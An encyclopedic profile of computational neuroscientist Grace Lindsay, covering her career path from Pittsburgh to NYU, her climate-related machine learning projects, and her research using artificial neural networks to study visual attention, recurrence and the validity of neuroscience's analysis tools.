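# Grace Lindsay: career and work between neuroscience and artificial intelligence

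## Education and career: Pittsburgh, Freiburg, Columbia, London and New York

Grace Lindsay is a computational neuroscientist at New York University (NYU). She mainly studies how the brain processes visual information and how attention changes that processing, using artificial neural networks. More recently, she has also applied machine learning to climate change. She is listed as an assistant professor of psychology and data science in the NYU Center for Data Science's *Joint Faculty* list, which is recent enough to announce a colleague's arrival in September 2026, and in a November 2026 version of *Grace Lindsay*, her contributor page at the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. The engineering school's page, NYU Tandon's *Grace Lindsay*, lists her as assistant professor of psychology and neural science and assistant professor of data science.

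Computational neuroscience, also called theoretical neuroscience, is the study of the brain through mathematical models and computer simulation. A model can be as small as a few equations for the electrical behaviour of one cell, or large enough to represent a whole sensory system. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, each of which combines the signals it receives and passes on a result. During training, the program uses example data to adjust the strengths of the connections until its outputs improve. A convolutional neural network is a version for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture in each layer. It can identify the objects in a photograph.

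In biology, attention is the brain's ability to adjust its processing to favour what matters for the task. Lindsay's example, in Faculty Advance's *Grace Lindsay*, an NYU faculty spotlight, is a person hunting for keys, whose visual system gets better at spotting shiny things. Engineers also use the word for a different operation in the transformer networks behind chatbots. Even within neuroscience, the word covers various concepts. On Lindsay Lab's *Research* page, Lindsay grants that attention is hard to define productively and settles for what these concepts share, an effect on behaviour that usually helps. Artificial networks interest her for this reason, because they perform difficult tasks with populations of simple units, so a researcher can change the activity of some units and measure whether the network gets better or worse.

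### Pittsburgh and Freiburg

Lindsay became interested in neuroscience through a high-school psychology class, which left her more curious about the biology behind behaviour than about behaviour itself. According to Stories of WiN's *Dr. Grace Lindsay*, a profile in a series on women in neuroscience, she searched the web for "biopsychology" to see whether the field existed. She began planning a career in it once she learned that most doctoral programmes in the sciences pay their students.

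Lindsay studied neuroscience at the University of Pittsburgh, where she did experiments with a rat model of obsessive-compulsive disorder and a mouse model of depression. (A "model" here is an animal with traits that resemble some part of the human illness.) Pittsburgh had a strong reputation in computational neuroscience, but she had no interest in the field. She thought it assumed that the brain works like a modern computer, which struck her as ridiculous.

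A talk by Brent Doiron, a mathematics professor at Pittsburgh who worked on the brain, changed her mind. Doiron described a single neuron with a series of equations, then showed how to combine the equations of several neurons to understand what a circuit does. This method does not require the brain to resemble a computer, because the equations describe the cells and a computer is at most a tool for solving them. Lindsay felt that she had found the account of the bare mechanism she had wanted since high school. Doiron became one of the two advisers of her undergraduate thesis, and she gave up a second major in philosophy to make room for more mathematics. The story comes from her own recollection in a February 2020 interview, and nobody else's account of the talk is on record, but her later work confirms the change of subject.

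Towards the end of her degree, she attended a Society for Neuroscience conference, and the size of the field overwhelmed her. "It broke me!" she told Stories of WiN. She no longer felt confident writing the statement of research interests that graduate applications require, so she applied for internships and research fellowships instead of going straight on to a doctorate. She spent a year at the Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience in Freiburg, Germany, where she worked on her programming and mathematics and got to know the subfields of computational neuroscience well enough to choose among them.

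### Columbia

Lindsay took her doctorate in Neurobiology and Behavior at Columbia University in New York, where she worked in Ken Miller's laboratory at the Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. Her thesis, *Modeling the impact of internal state on sensory processing* (Lindsay, 2017), used computational models to study how arousal, attention and memory alter sensory processing.

In an NYU spotlight, Lindsay named Miller as an influential mentor who showed her by example how to be "an honest scientist and a good person". She told Faculty Advance that academics feel pressure to be flashy or exaggerate their results, and that seeing people contribute in a more balanced way was good for her in her formative years.

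Google named Lindsay a PhD Fellow in March 2016. *Announcing the 2016 Google PhD Fellows* (Rennaker, 2016) explained that the company had started the fellowships in 2009 to support graduate students in computer science and related disciplines. That year's class for North America, Europe and the Middle East had 39 members, three of them in computational neuroscience: Lindsay, Cameron Chen at Princeton and Martino Sorbaro Sindaci at Edinburgh. The award is an early sign that a technology company saw her kind of brain modelling as close to its own field.

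According to an author's note to Lindsay's *I Don't Know If I'm a Scientist* (2013), an article on Scientific American's website, she received her Pittsburgh degree in 2011, then held the Freiburg fellowship, and was a second-year doctoral candidate in July 2013. Since she spent one year in Germany, she must have begun at Columbia in 2012. Columbia's repository posted her thesis on 12 December 2017, but the dissertation database ProQuest lists it as Lindsay (2018), *Modeling the Impact of Internal State on Sensory Processing*. The author biography in The Portobello Bookshop's *Models of the Mind*, a listing for her popular book, also gives 2018 for the PhD. She probably deposited the thesis in December and received the degree in the new year. This fits Lindsay Lab's *Explaining Myself*, a blog post of October 2022 in which she described herself as four years out of a six-year PhD. The December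 2017 date for the thesis is firm, but none of these documents gives the day of conferral, so 2018 is only the better-supported year for the degree.

### London

Lindsay went from Columbia to University College London (UCL) as a research fellow shared between the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a theory group, and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, an institute for research on neural circuits and behaviour. The centre formally opened in 2016 with Tom Mrsic-Flogel as its director, according to Gatsby's *Sainsbury Wellcome Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour*. Lindsay belonged to his laboratory and to Maneesh Sahani's, and worked on models of recurrent visual processing, in which network connections send activity back within a layer or to an earlier one.

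UCL had created the fellowship to link the two places, and it suited Lindsay, who had worked with rats and mice before she learned to model neurons mathematically. Theorists who work alone depend on other people's data, which often come from experiments that weren't designed to test their theories. In London, Lindsay built her models alongside a laboratory that studied vision in mice. According to Stories of WiN, the plan was to test the models directly with behavioural experiments and use the results to revise them.

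Convolutional networks had predicted neural activity and behaviour well in primates but had been less successful with the mouse visual system. Simons Foundation's *Grace Lindsay, Ph.D* describes a project on this problem, with Sahani as principal investigator and Andrada-Maria Marica as the fellow. The researchers would first work out which tasks the mouse's different secondary visual areas perform and find sets of images that represent those tasks. They would then train a network with an architecture inspired by those areas and compare its learned activity with recordings from mice. Finally, they would analyse the trained network to understand how it worked. The description also names Sonja Hofer, alongside Mrsic-Flogel, as head of the experimental laboratory.

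No available record shows when the fellowship began or ended. Lindsay was in London by the time of her interview of 28 February 2020, and she was still a joint fellow on 3 March 2021, when Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Modelling the mind with mathematics* (2021) announced her book. A seminar listing from December 2021, however, describes her as a postdoc at Columbia. Her later biographies don't mention this post, and NYU Center for Data Science's *Grace Lindsay* lists the London fellowship as the last stage of her training. The listing probably gave an out-of-date affiliation, but she could have returned briefly to Columbia before starting at NYU.

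### New York University

In 2021 NYU advertised a post titled *Assistant Professor of Psychology and Data Science (tenure-track)*, with full consideration for applications received by 1 December and a planned start in September 2022. The advertisement names no candidate, but it was almost certainly for the job Lindsay got, because its title and timing closely match her appointment. Her laboratory opened in autumn 2022, according to Lindsay Lab's *Team* page.

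Lindsay holds a joint appointment in NYU's Department of Psychology and Center for Data Science, and the university expected whoever took the post to teach for both. Prospective doctoral students can apply to her laboratory through the data science programme or psychology's programme in cognition and perception. The group has also included students from other fields, among them a doctoral student in urban systems and another, Nikhil Bhattasali, whom she advises jointly with the computer scientist Lerrel Pinto.

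NYU created the post as part of a "cluster hire", in which a university recruits several people around one theme instead of filling each department's vacancies separately. The theme was Minds, Brains, and Machines, a campus-wide initiative that Antonio Merlo, dean of the Faculty of Arts and Science, launched. It began with a conference on human and machine intelligence and then turned to hiring, with the aim of connecting data science, psychology, the Center for Neural Science and the Flatiron Institute, a research institute in the city. NYU Center for Data Science's *Minds, Brains, and Machines (MBM)* states the initiative's purpose as two questions: how machine intelligence can improve the understanding of natural intelligence, and how natural intelligence can guide the design of machines. Lindsay's research since Columbia had mostly addressed the first, using networks from computer vision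 as models of the visual system.

The initiative's key faculty include machine-learning researchers and the philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers. Lindsay, who had once dropped philosophy for mathematics, told Faculty Advance that she found it compelling to see the university explicitly link philosophy with computer science and neuroscience. She thought that belonging to the cluster had made her more active in considering how her research connects with people in other fields. In November 2024 she was billed at the initiative's colloquium with David Bau of Northeastern University, who specializes in interpretability, research that tries to explain how a trained artificial network produces its outputs.

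Her recent work still spans neuroscience and AI. She and Pinto supervised *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a paper on movement in a simulated rat body. An institute for research on AI assistants, funded by the US National Science Foundation, supported her work on the paper. Lindsay and her NYU colleague Todd Gureckis were the local organisers of the annual conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) in New York in August 2026. They opened it together, as shown in the recording of CCN's *Opening Remarks* (2026).

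### Climate research and teaching

When Lindsay set up her laboratory's website, she gave it the tagline "Artificial neural networks for psychology, neuroscience, and climate change", and her first blog post explained why climate change was there. She had started reading about it during the pandemic, and by early 2021 working out how bad it would get had become a priority. She found the answers paralysing. At first she responded through her purchases and donations, and then it occurred to her that she could work on the problem.

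Lindsay reasoned in Lindsay Lab's post that changing subject and skills at the same time is hard, so she kept a skill she already had, machine learning, and applied it to climate. She joined online communities, took courses and found some openings in climate data science, as a sideline to her postdoctoral work. She hesitated to go further because other people knew as much about climate as she knew about modelling neurons. She was unsure whether giving up her expertise to become a novice was worth it for her or for the field that had trained her.

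The NYU post meant that she did not have to choose between neuroscience and climate research. By her own account, her computational work on the brain was the main reason for the data science half of her title. But the title also gave her a department where studying satellite images is as legitimate as studying neurons, and she saw a chance to make her climate sideline a proper part of her research. In October 2022, her climate work consisted of a single project. She openly acknowledged the risk, saying, "I don't know if academia is built for this kind of split interest." She described climate as the more important area, and time spent on anything else as "a pure indulgence".

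The two halves of her research share techniques. Much of the climate work consists of analysing aerial and satellite images, and software that finds objects in ordinary photographs can be trained to find them in these images too. One of her projects uses satellite images to track the spread of rooftop solar panels in Puerto Rico, and so the island's move to renewable energy. Puerto Rico is a suitable place to study this because, after Hurricane Maria in 2017, many organisations asked whether solar power could make its electricity grid more resilient and help its poorer households.

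She also leads the Beaver Lab at Collaborative Earth, a non-profit organisation. Beaver dams create ponds and wetlands that improve water quality, foster biodiversity and can limit the spread of wildfire. Stanford Woods Institute's *How reintroducing beavers can build watershed resilience* describes these effects in its account of other researchers' work. Conservationists who want to reintroduce beavers need to know how large the effects are at a given site. A webinar notice on the Martinez Beavers website describes a tool that Lindsay offers for this purpose. Users upload the locations of dams, and the tool guides them through an analysis of the dams' ecological effects using satellite data, including an index of green vegetation. The notice also describes plans for models that would predict where new dams would do the most good.

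Her teaching follows the same division. Lindsay Lab's *Teaching* lists Data Literacy for Psychology in the autumn and Machine Learning for Climate Change in the spring. In 2023 the climate course covered one problem at a time, from the energy use of buildings to food waste and climate migration. For 2024 she rebuilt it around research papers and paired most climate topics with a method. Damage to the oceans was paired with convolutional networks, transport with reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), and the power grid with networks designed for data in the form of a graph. The students are data science undergraduates who mostly arrive without a background or a strong interest in climate, and a research project of their own design makes up the largest part of the grade. Some have told her that the course made them more interested in a career in sustainability,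 though no survey backs this up.

She started a YouTube channel, "5 Minute Papers on AI for the Planet", which condenses research papers on AI and the environment for a wider audience. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2025) linked the channel to her view that climate applications of machine learning are mostly engineering problems that need concrete solutions and don't involve the philosophical debates of other sciences. She chooses her climate projects with outside users in mind. She told Faculty Advance that if she could not work in academia, she could see herself at a government agency or a non-profit that uses technology against climate change.

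## Simulation experiments: brain mechanisms in image-recognition networks

In her simulation experiments, Lindsay takes a network that can do a perceptual task, adds a mechanism that neuroscientists have observed or proposed in the brain, and measures how the network's activity and accuracy change. The approach grew out of her doctoral thesis. There she first tried to reproduce how activity in the auditory cortex changes when an animal listens actively instead of passively. She then studied how visual attention affects performance, using a large abstract model of the visual system and a smaller one closer to real brain circuits. Finally, she modelled how the task at hand comes to influence activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This model used a simplified form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Both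 visual models led to papers, the large one with Ken Miller and the smaller one with Daniel Rubin and Miller.

### Attention in an object-recognition network

Experimenters had known for decades that attention changes the firing of visual neurons and improves performance on difficult visual tasks. But they had mostly observed the two effects together, which left open whether the change in firing causes the improvement.

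In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model* (2018), Lindsay and Miller tested this by building the feature similarity gain model into a network. According to this hypothesis, attention scales a neuron's response up or down depending on how much the neuron prefers the attended feature. A neuron "prefers" whatever makes it respond most. If someone is looking for a blue phone, neurons that prefer blue should respond more strongly across the whole field of view, and neurons that prefer other colours less strongly.

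They used VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014 with 13 convolutional layers, already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each layer contains many feature maps, each a grid of units that apply the same filter at different positions to detect one feature wherever it appears. Earlier research had found that the network's early layers best predict activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and its late layers in an area selective for objects.

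Lindsay and Miller replaced the network's last layer with 20 yes/no classifiers, one for each object category, such as wall clock, artichoke and bathtub. They trained each classifier on 35 ordinary photographs of its object and 35 without it. The test images were harder, with either two photographs laid transparently over each other or four arranged in a grid. Half contained the object, so guessing would score 50%. Without attention, the classifiers averaged 64.4% on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids.

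To add attention, the researchers first had to measure what each feature map prefers. A map's tuning value for a category, f, is a measure of how strongly it responds to that category compared with its average response:

f = (average response to the category − average response to all images) ÷ standard deviation of the responses

When the network attends to the category, every unit in the map follows the rule that Lindsay and Miller give for multiplicative attention:

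activity = (1 + β × f) × input

Here β is the strength of attention, and a value of zero means no attention. The rule applies to positive inputs, because a unit with a negative input outputs zero.

Suppose a feature map's response averages 10 across all the images, with a standard deviation of 5, and 11.9 across images of wall clocks. Its tuning value for clocks is 1.9 ÷ 5, or 0.38, the average size of the tuning values in the study. With β at 0.75, roughly the best strength in the later layers, the multiplier is 1 + 0.75 × 0.38 = 1.285. Attention to clocks then raises a unit's activity in this map from 20 to 25.7. In a map with a tuning value of −0.38, the same attention lowers a unit's activity from 20 to 14.3.

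Attention worked best at the end of the network. At the last convolutional layer alone, it improved accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and 22.8 points on the grids. These are best-case figures, because the researchers picked the most effective strength for each category. The improvement depended on the pattern of the changes. Performance fell when the researchers reversed the signs of the tuning values, and a control that scaled activity without regard to tuning did not produce the benefit.

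With attention applied at moderate strength in the last layer, the network found many more of the objects that were present and produced only a few more false positives. At higher strengths, false positives increased until overall accuracy dropped. This is expected because attention to clocks, for example, pushes the network's response to every image towards "clock", even when the image doesn't contain one.

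People show a similar trade-off. In most of the published experiments that Lindsay and Miller collected, a cue about what to look for increased both correct detections and false alarms. Reproducing the cue's effect in the model required a change in activity of about 5%, compared with about 7% recorded in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain. The model fitted a second monkey study less well. Matching the animals' improvement required a change of roughly 12%, but neurons in the visual area V4 had increased their firing by only 3.6%. Other changes, such as in how neurons' activity is correlated, probably contribute to the animals' improvement. When the journal's reviewers asked whether such magnitudes can be compared, Lindsay and Miller defended the comparison only to within an order of magnitude.

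### What a unit prefers and what it does

Neuroscientists usually describe a neuron by what it responds to, because they can control the picture an animal sees and record the response. Finding out how the neuron's activity affects the animal's decision is much harder. In a network, this is a routine calculation. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards from the error in the network's answer to calculate how each part contributed to it. Lindsay and Miller used it to obtain gradient values, which measure how a unit's activity should change to make the network more likely to report a given category.

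The correlation between tuning values and gradient values was only about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to about 0.5 in the last ones. The two would agree if the feature similarity gain model described the ideal form of attention. Even close to the output, some feature maps responded strongly to a category but had negative gradient values for it, so boosting them made the network less likely to recognise the object.

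The researchers then applied attention according to gradient values. At the last layers, the best improvement was the same as with tuning values. Gradient values did significantly better in the middle of the network, at layers 5 to 8 for overlaid images and 5 to 9 for grids. Tuning values do worse there because boosting the units that prefer clocks, for example, in one layer doesn't necessarily boost the units that prefer clocks in the next.

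Applying attention at an earlier layer according to gradient values produced activity at the final layer that resembled the predictions of the feature similarity gain model, even though attention had not followed that model's rule. A neuroscientist who sees this pattern in one brain area therefore can't conclude that attention acts on that area according to tuning, because it may have acted on an earlier area by a different rule.

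Lindsay and Miller repeated the study with striped patterns, which are more common in monkey experiments, and the later layers again gave the largest improvement (14.4 points, at layer 10). They also proposed an experiment to test which of the two accounts holds in a living brain. An animal sees two striped patterns with different orientations and colours, and a cue tells it which orientation to attend to. It reports the colour of the pattern with that orientation in one task and whether the orientation is present in the other, while researchers record from the same neurons. If attention follows tuning, the neurons' activity should change in the same way in both tasks, because the attended orientation is the same. If it follows gradients, the changes should differ, because the tasks require different answers.

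Probably no one had run this experiment decisively by 2023, when *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance in a neural network attention model* still described it as unknown whether, or how, biological systems can compute such gradients. The study did support the other half of the 2018 result. In a network matched to human performance on a spatial attention task, amplifying units' responses improved accuracy, but shifting or shrinking the image regions they respond to, at the scale expected in primates, did not.

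### Objections from the reviewers

In a letter that eLife published with the paper, the reviewers doubted that gradient-based attention was biologically plausible, since it was unclear how decision-making areas of the brain would obtain the gradients. Lindsay and Miller answered that the brain could learn the right connections from the timing of activity. When a neuron in an early area helps make a neuron in a later area fire, the feedback connection from the later neuron to the earlier one could strengthen. Later areas would then learn to target the cells that drive them. Lindsay and Miller argued in the paper that it is harder to imagine how the brain would learn to target cells by their tuning. Their proposed mechanism makes the gradient account possible, but they did not simulate the learning process.

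Another objection was that convolutional networks recognise objects by very different features from those people use. Lindsay and Miller added a warning about this to the introduction. The reviewers also wanted them to remove a result in which applying attention at all layers at once worked no better than applying it at the best single layer, because they had tried only a narrow range of strengths. Lindsay and Miller conceded that their search was not exhaustive and moved the result to the supplement. In response to the letter, they also gave the proposed animal experiment, previously described in the discussion, its own figure in the results.

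*The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) raised a different problem with Lindsay and Miller's model, which had replaced the network's 1,000-way output with yes/no classifiers. A brain does not rebuild itself for each task, so the later model kept the original output and used attention to reconfigure the existing network.

The 2018 study shows that a change in gain like the one seen in neurons is enough to improve recognition in a network organised roughly like the visual system. Recordings alone could not establish this, because attention changes many things in the brain at once. The simulation does not show that the brain improves recognition this way. Even in the simulation, tuning and gradients produced equally large benefits at the last layers, so one cannot tell from the size of a benefit there which rule produced it.

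### A circuit that could produce the effect

In VGG-16, a programmer can multiply a unit's activity directly, but a brain has to do this with cells that excite or inhibit one another. Lindsay, Rubin and Miller studied this problem in 2019 with an existing model of the visual cortex, the stabilized supralinear network. Its cells excite one another and respond more than proportionally as their input grows, but strong inhibition keeps their activity from growing out of control.

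In this model, attention is a small extra input to the excitatory cells that represent the attended place or feature. The circuit's connections amplify this input, so excitatory and inhibitory cells both become more active and their responses increase by roughly a constant factor. The circuit therefore produces the multiplication that was assumed in the 2018 network.

The researchers built four versions of the model, from a single pair of cells to a two-dimensional map of the visual cortex, and compared them with published recordings. In one test, they showed a model cell a pattern at its preferred orientation, then added a second pattern at right angles, which suppressed the cell's response. Attention to the preferred pattern weakened the suppression, and attention to the other one strengthened it, as in monkeys. In the two-dimensional version, the cells most affected by a second pattern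 were also the most affected by attention, which again matched recordings. The model also reproduced how attention makes neurons' responses less variable from trial to trial.

Finally, the researchers placed one of the circuits inside a convolutional network and showed that attention improved the network's detection of objects. This connected the behaviour of cells to performance on a task within a single model. The work still did not identify which pathway the brain uses, because most of the results were similar when the researchers made attention inhibit the inhibitory cells instead of exciting the excitatory ones.

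### More time to look

People also recognise difficult images better if they have longer to process them. In *Connecting performance benefits on visual tasks to neural mechanisms using convolutional neural networks*, a seminar given after her move to NYU, Lindsay (2022) presented extra viewing time and attention as two cases of the same problem of how a change in neural activity improves performance. People may need only 20 milliseconds to recognise a clear picture, but they need longer for a noisy one and do worse if a meaningless second image interrupts them. Many neuroscientists therefore think that recurrence helps with degraded images.

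Recurrence in the visual system comes in two anatomical forms: lateral connections, within an area, and feedback connections, from a later area to an earlier one. At UCL, Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani (2022), in *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies than task-trained ones*, tested whether the two forms do different jobs. They trained a small four-layer network to recognise clean images of handwritten digits and then froze its connections. To this fixed core they added recurrence at the first layer in four ways:

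- Predictive feedback, from the second layer to the first, learned to reconstruct the first layer's response to clean images.
- Surround suppression, a lateral mechanism found throughout the visual system, let units excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away. It required no training.
- Task-trained feedback had the same anatomy as predictive feedback but learned directly to classify degraded images.
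- Task-trained lateral connections learned the same task within the first layer.

The researchers built five cores from different random starting points and trained two copies of each learned form of recurrence on every core. They degraded the digits with pixel noise, blur, low contrast or small blocks that hid parts of the image. The main analyses used a level of degradation that cut the core's accuracy to about 35%. All four kinds of recurrence raised accuracy above that level, and the task-trained networks improved most, as expected from their training. Predictive feedback helped significantly only with pixel noise and blur.

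Training mattered more than anatomy. The two task-trained networks, one with feedback connections and the other with lateral connections, made similar mistakes and changed the first layer's activity in similar ways. Each resembled the other more than it resembled the biologically inspired network with the same anatomy.

To find out how the networks succeeded, the researchers compared the response to a damaged digit with the response to its clean original. They called the change in this correlation de-noising:

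d = correlation with the clean response after recurrence − correlation before recurrence

If the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, d is 0.1. With predictive feedback, d was positive from the first layer on, so the network made the damaged digit look more like a clean one. In the task-trained networks, d was mostly negative at the first layer but positive at later layers. Their recurrence pushed the images further apart, into patterns of activity that the core did not normally use, and the fixed connections above turned these patterns into something easier to classify.

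Earlier studies had taken de-noising in later visual areas as evidence that recurrence in those areas matters. This result suggests that experimenters should be careful with that inference, because all the recurrence in these networks acted on the first layer, and the later layers only inherited its effects.

Lindsay and colleagues also applied their measures to existing brain scans of five people who had looked at blurred and clean versions of 20 photographs. One person's scans gave reasonably strong support to predictive feedback, and none strongly supported the task-trained strategy. The sample was small, and the scanner took one measurement every two seconds, which is far too slow to follow recurrence as it happens. The networks were also limited to classifying digits, a much narrower task than those for which vision evolved. The researchers suggested that richer tasks might reveal a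 difference between lateral and feedback connections.

### The effect of the learning method

An earlier UCL project had examined training more directly. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs emerge from supervised, unsupervised, and reinforcement learning* (2021) compared eight convolutional networks that had the same architecture but learned in different ways. All were trained on the same family of images, which showed scenes from the viewer's own position. Lindsay wrote the paper with Mrsic-Flogel, Sahani and Josh Merel, who was then at the AI company DeepMind.

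The networks had the same architecture but learned in different ways. One learned by reinforcement, using visual input to guide its actions in a task with several parts. Others learned through supervised training, which provides the correct answers, or unsupervised training, which requires finding structure in the images without them. The networks represented the images differently, so a match or mismatch between a network and the brain may reflect how the network learned as much as how it is built. This matters for the mouse research that Lindsay joined in London, because nobody knew exactly which tasks had shaped the different visual areas.

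### After the 2018 network

The attention study is now dated. Its network, VGG-16, has no recurrence and lacks the layer-skipping connections that computer-vision networks already used by 2018. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026) describes a recurrent network with built-in attention that covers far more of the ways people use attention. The network can follow cues, search for a target, separate a figure from its background and find an item that stands out from the rest. Its attention mechanism also made it learn object recognition faster and more accurately.

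The 2026 model also reproduces some failures of human attention, including inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else. Some of its units behave like neurons that signal which side of an edge belongs to an object. The model resembles human perception only qualitatively, so it does not show whether attention in the brain follows tuning or gradients.

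## Proposals for testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks

Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani analysed their recurrent networks' activity much as neuroscientists analyse brain recordings, to find out how the networks recognised damaged digits. In her abstract for a talk in the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar*, Lindsay moves from this study to the question of whether neuroscience's tools suit systems that spread their processing over many units, and presents a plan for testing the tools on artificial networks. Lindsay (2022) gives the full argument for the plan in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*.

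### Why the tools need testing

Neuroscientists record from more neurons and brain regions every year, and they share a loose set of methods to interpret the results. A method's developers check that it is mathematically sound, and its users can see whether it finds anything interesting. Lindsay asks whether it routinely leads to a correct account of how neural activity produces behaviour. This is hard to judge from the published literature because researchers seldom report unsuccessful analyses.

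Neuroscientists risk accepting a convincing but false explanation, because brain activity is so complicated that almost any analysis will find some pattern in it. Feeling that one has understood the activity is weak evidence of being right. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver: "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

Lindsay wants an understanding at roughly the algorithmic level described by the vision scientist David Marr, which means a short account of the steps by which a system turns inputs into outputs, without most of the detail about individual neurons. One example is the idea that the visual areas "untangle" images, with each area separating the activity patterns for different objects a little further until the brain can easily tell the objects apart from any angle. Experimenters can derive predictions from this idea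 even though it is not a quantitative model. She grants that people will disagree about which accounts are satisfactory.

The best experiment for testing an account of how a brain works is often impossible in an animal. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit at once, alter any connection and even intervene during training. A researcher who uses a tool to form a hypothesis about how the network works can therefore design an experiment to test it and run it straight away. Lindsay calls the result "experimentally-validated understanding". A neuroscientist whose explanation falls short can also blame input from an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state, but these excuses are not available when every unit in a network has been recorded.

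Developers usually test a new method on synthetic data with a right answer they built in. Lindsay thinks this test is too easy, because people who know the answer may reach it partly through that knowledge, and because simple synthetic data favour methods that find the kinds of mechanism people already expect. Researchers know every connection strength in a trained network but not the algorithm the connections carry out, so they are about as ignorant of it as they are of the brain's. Lindsay counts this as an advantage, since the follow-up experiment can show whether the method was right even if nobody knew the answer beforehand.

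In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording proposed testing neuroscience's methods on a simulated microprocessor. Lindsay prefers artificial networks because they share more of the brain's basic properties. Their units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, and trained networks have predicted activity in several brain areas.

Studies of artificial networks had already cast doubt on some of neuroscience's popular tools. Several, including Lindsay and Miller's attention paper, found that how selectively a unit responds is a poor predictor of how much it matters for the task. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* overstates this result by describing highly selective units as having nothing to do with the network's ability to identify things. The correlations reported in 2018 were weak to moderate, not zero. Lindsay also cites work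 by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues on representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. In recurrent networks, the results depended partly on features unrelated to the network's function. An analysis of how activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

### The roadmap, with one tool as an example

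The first step in Lindsay's plan is to check that a network meets the assumptions of the tool being tested. Some tools fail this check. Neuroscientists study noise correlations, for example, by measuring how neurons vary together when an animal sees the same thing repeatedly, but most artificial networks respond identically every time. A researcher could add noise, but the choice of noise would largely determine the result. Brain oscillations pose a similar problem. Other differences are easier to fix. A real neuron generally either excites or inhibits its targets, while an artificial unit can do both, but researchers know how to train networks that follow the biological rule.

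Plenty of tools remain. Lindsay's list includes methods that summarise the activity of many neurons with a few numbers, methods that measure what information a population carries, network analyses borrowed from graph theory, and analyses that researchers invent for a single experiment. She suggests trying one tool on many networks, or many tools on one network, and grading each outcome:

- The tool gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
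- The result offers some intuition but is too vague to act on.
- The result is clear enough to guide a new experiment.
- The new experiment confirms what the tool suggested.

Her worked example is demixed principal component analysis (dPCA), applied to a network that has learned to classify handwritten digits despite several types of added noise. If one of its layers has 500 units, each image produces 500 numbers, too many to make sense of by eye. dPCA reduces them to a few components, each a weighted sum of the units' activity, and looks for components that vary with only one aspect of the task. In simplified form, it splits the activity into parts:

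activity = overall average + effect of the digit + effect of the noise type + interaction

The interaction covers cases such as a type of noise that changes the response to a 3 but not to a 7. For each component, the tool reports how much of the variation comes from each source.

If the digit accounts for 90% of the variation in one component and the noise type for 90% in another, a possible explanation is that the layer keeps information about the digit separate from information about the noise. If every component mixes the two, the analysis is inconclusive.

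To test the explanation, the researcher rebuilds the layer's activity without the noise components and runs the result through the rest of the network. If those components represent noise and play no part in identifying the digit, the network should classify more digits correctly. dPCA would receive the top grade for this network if accuracy improved. Otherwise, it would have produced a clear and testable explanation that the experiment did not support.

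The test could fail even if the explanation was right, because removing components may also create patterns of activity that the later layers never received in training, and these could lower accuracy. A control that removes other components of similar size would help to distinguish this effect from a wrong explanation.

Lindsay's paper proposes the experiment but does not carry it out. Its chart grading three tools on four networks only illustrates what a programme of tests might produce. She recommends that researchers choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every outcome, perhaps by registering the study beforehand, so that they don't report only their successes.

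### Would the results carry over to brains?

Lindsay argues that an artificial network doesn't have to work like a brain to be useful for testing a tool, as long as it meets the tool's assumptions. This is her reply to the objection that a tool might work on a network and fail on a brain, or the reverse. Neuroscientists would expect a good tool to be valid for two species doing the same task, even if the results showed that they do it differently. In the same way, a tool validated on networks could reveal that the brain works by another method.

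Critics may answer that some of the assumptions behind the tools are unstated. Evolution and development shaped the brain, largely through learning rules that act locally at each connection, whereas most artificial networks start from random connections and learn by backpropagation. Lindsay says researchers can study how much this difference matters by testing the tools on networks with more biological learning rules. She thinks the exercise would at least force neuroscientists to state the assumptions behind their tools.

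Her reply justifies trying the tools on networks, but a tool that works on a network may still fail on a brain. It may depend on complete recordings, which only a network provides, while neuroscientists usually record a small sample of the cells in a brain area. A tester could check for this by hiding most of the network's units. A failure on a network is also hard to interpret, since the cause may be peculiar to artificial networks. The tests would therefore be most useful for comparing tools and finding out when each one gives misleading results.

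A deeper objection is that a trained network may have no simple explanation. Lindsay asks why the brain should be any different in that case. She thinks both should have some description shorter than a full list of their connections and activity, though she offers no proof, and she would consider repeated failure to produce one an important finding for neuroscience. Some neuroscientists would rather explain a brain by its architecture, goals and learning rules than look for the algorithm it ends up with. Lindsay co-wrote a 2019 paper that urged the field in that direction, but her 2022 proposal retains the goal of finding the algorithm, which some of her co-authors on the earlier paper were ready to drop.

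She presented the argument in an online seminar on 11 February 2022, with the philosophers Rosa Cao of Stanford and Matteo Colombo of Tilburg as discussants, according to The Brains Blog's *Grace Lindsay to livestream “Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks”* (2022). No written record of their comments is available. She thanked both for their input in a version of the paper dated five days later, so they may have influenced it.

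### From testing tools to explaining behaviour

In March 2023, at an AI workshop at NYU, Lindsay proposed merging neuroscience, AI and neighbouring disciplines into one field called "neural systems understanding". The Transmitter reported her reason, which was that neuroscience had existed for more than a century and, in her opinion, was "not delivering". She had hoped that people who built artificial neural systems could come to neuroscientists for help.

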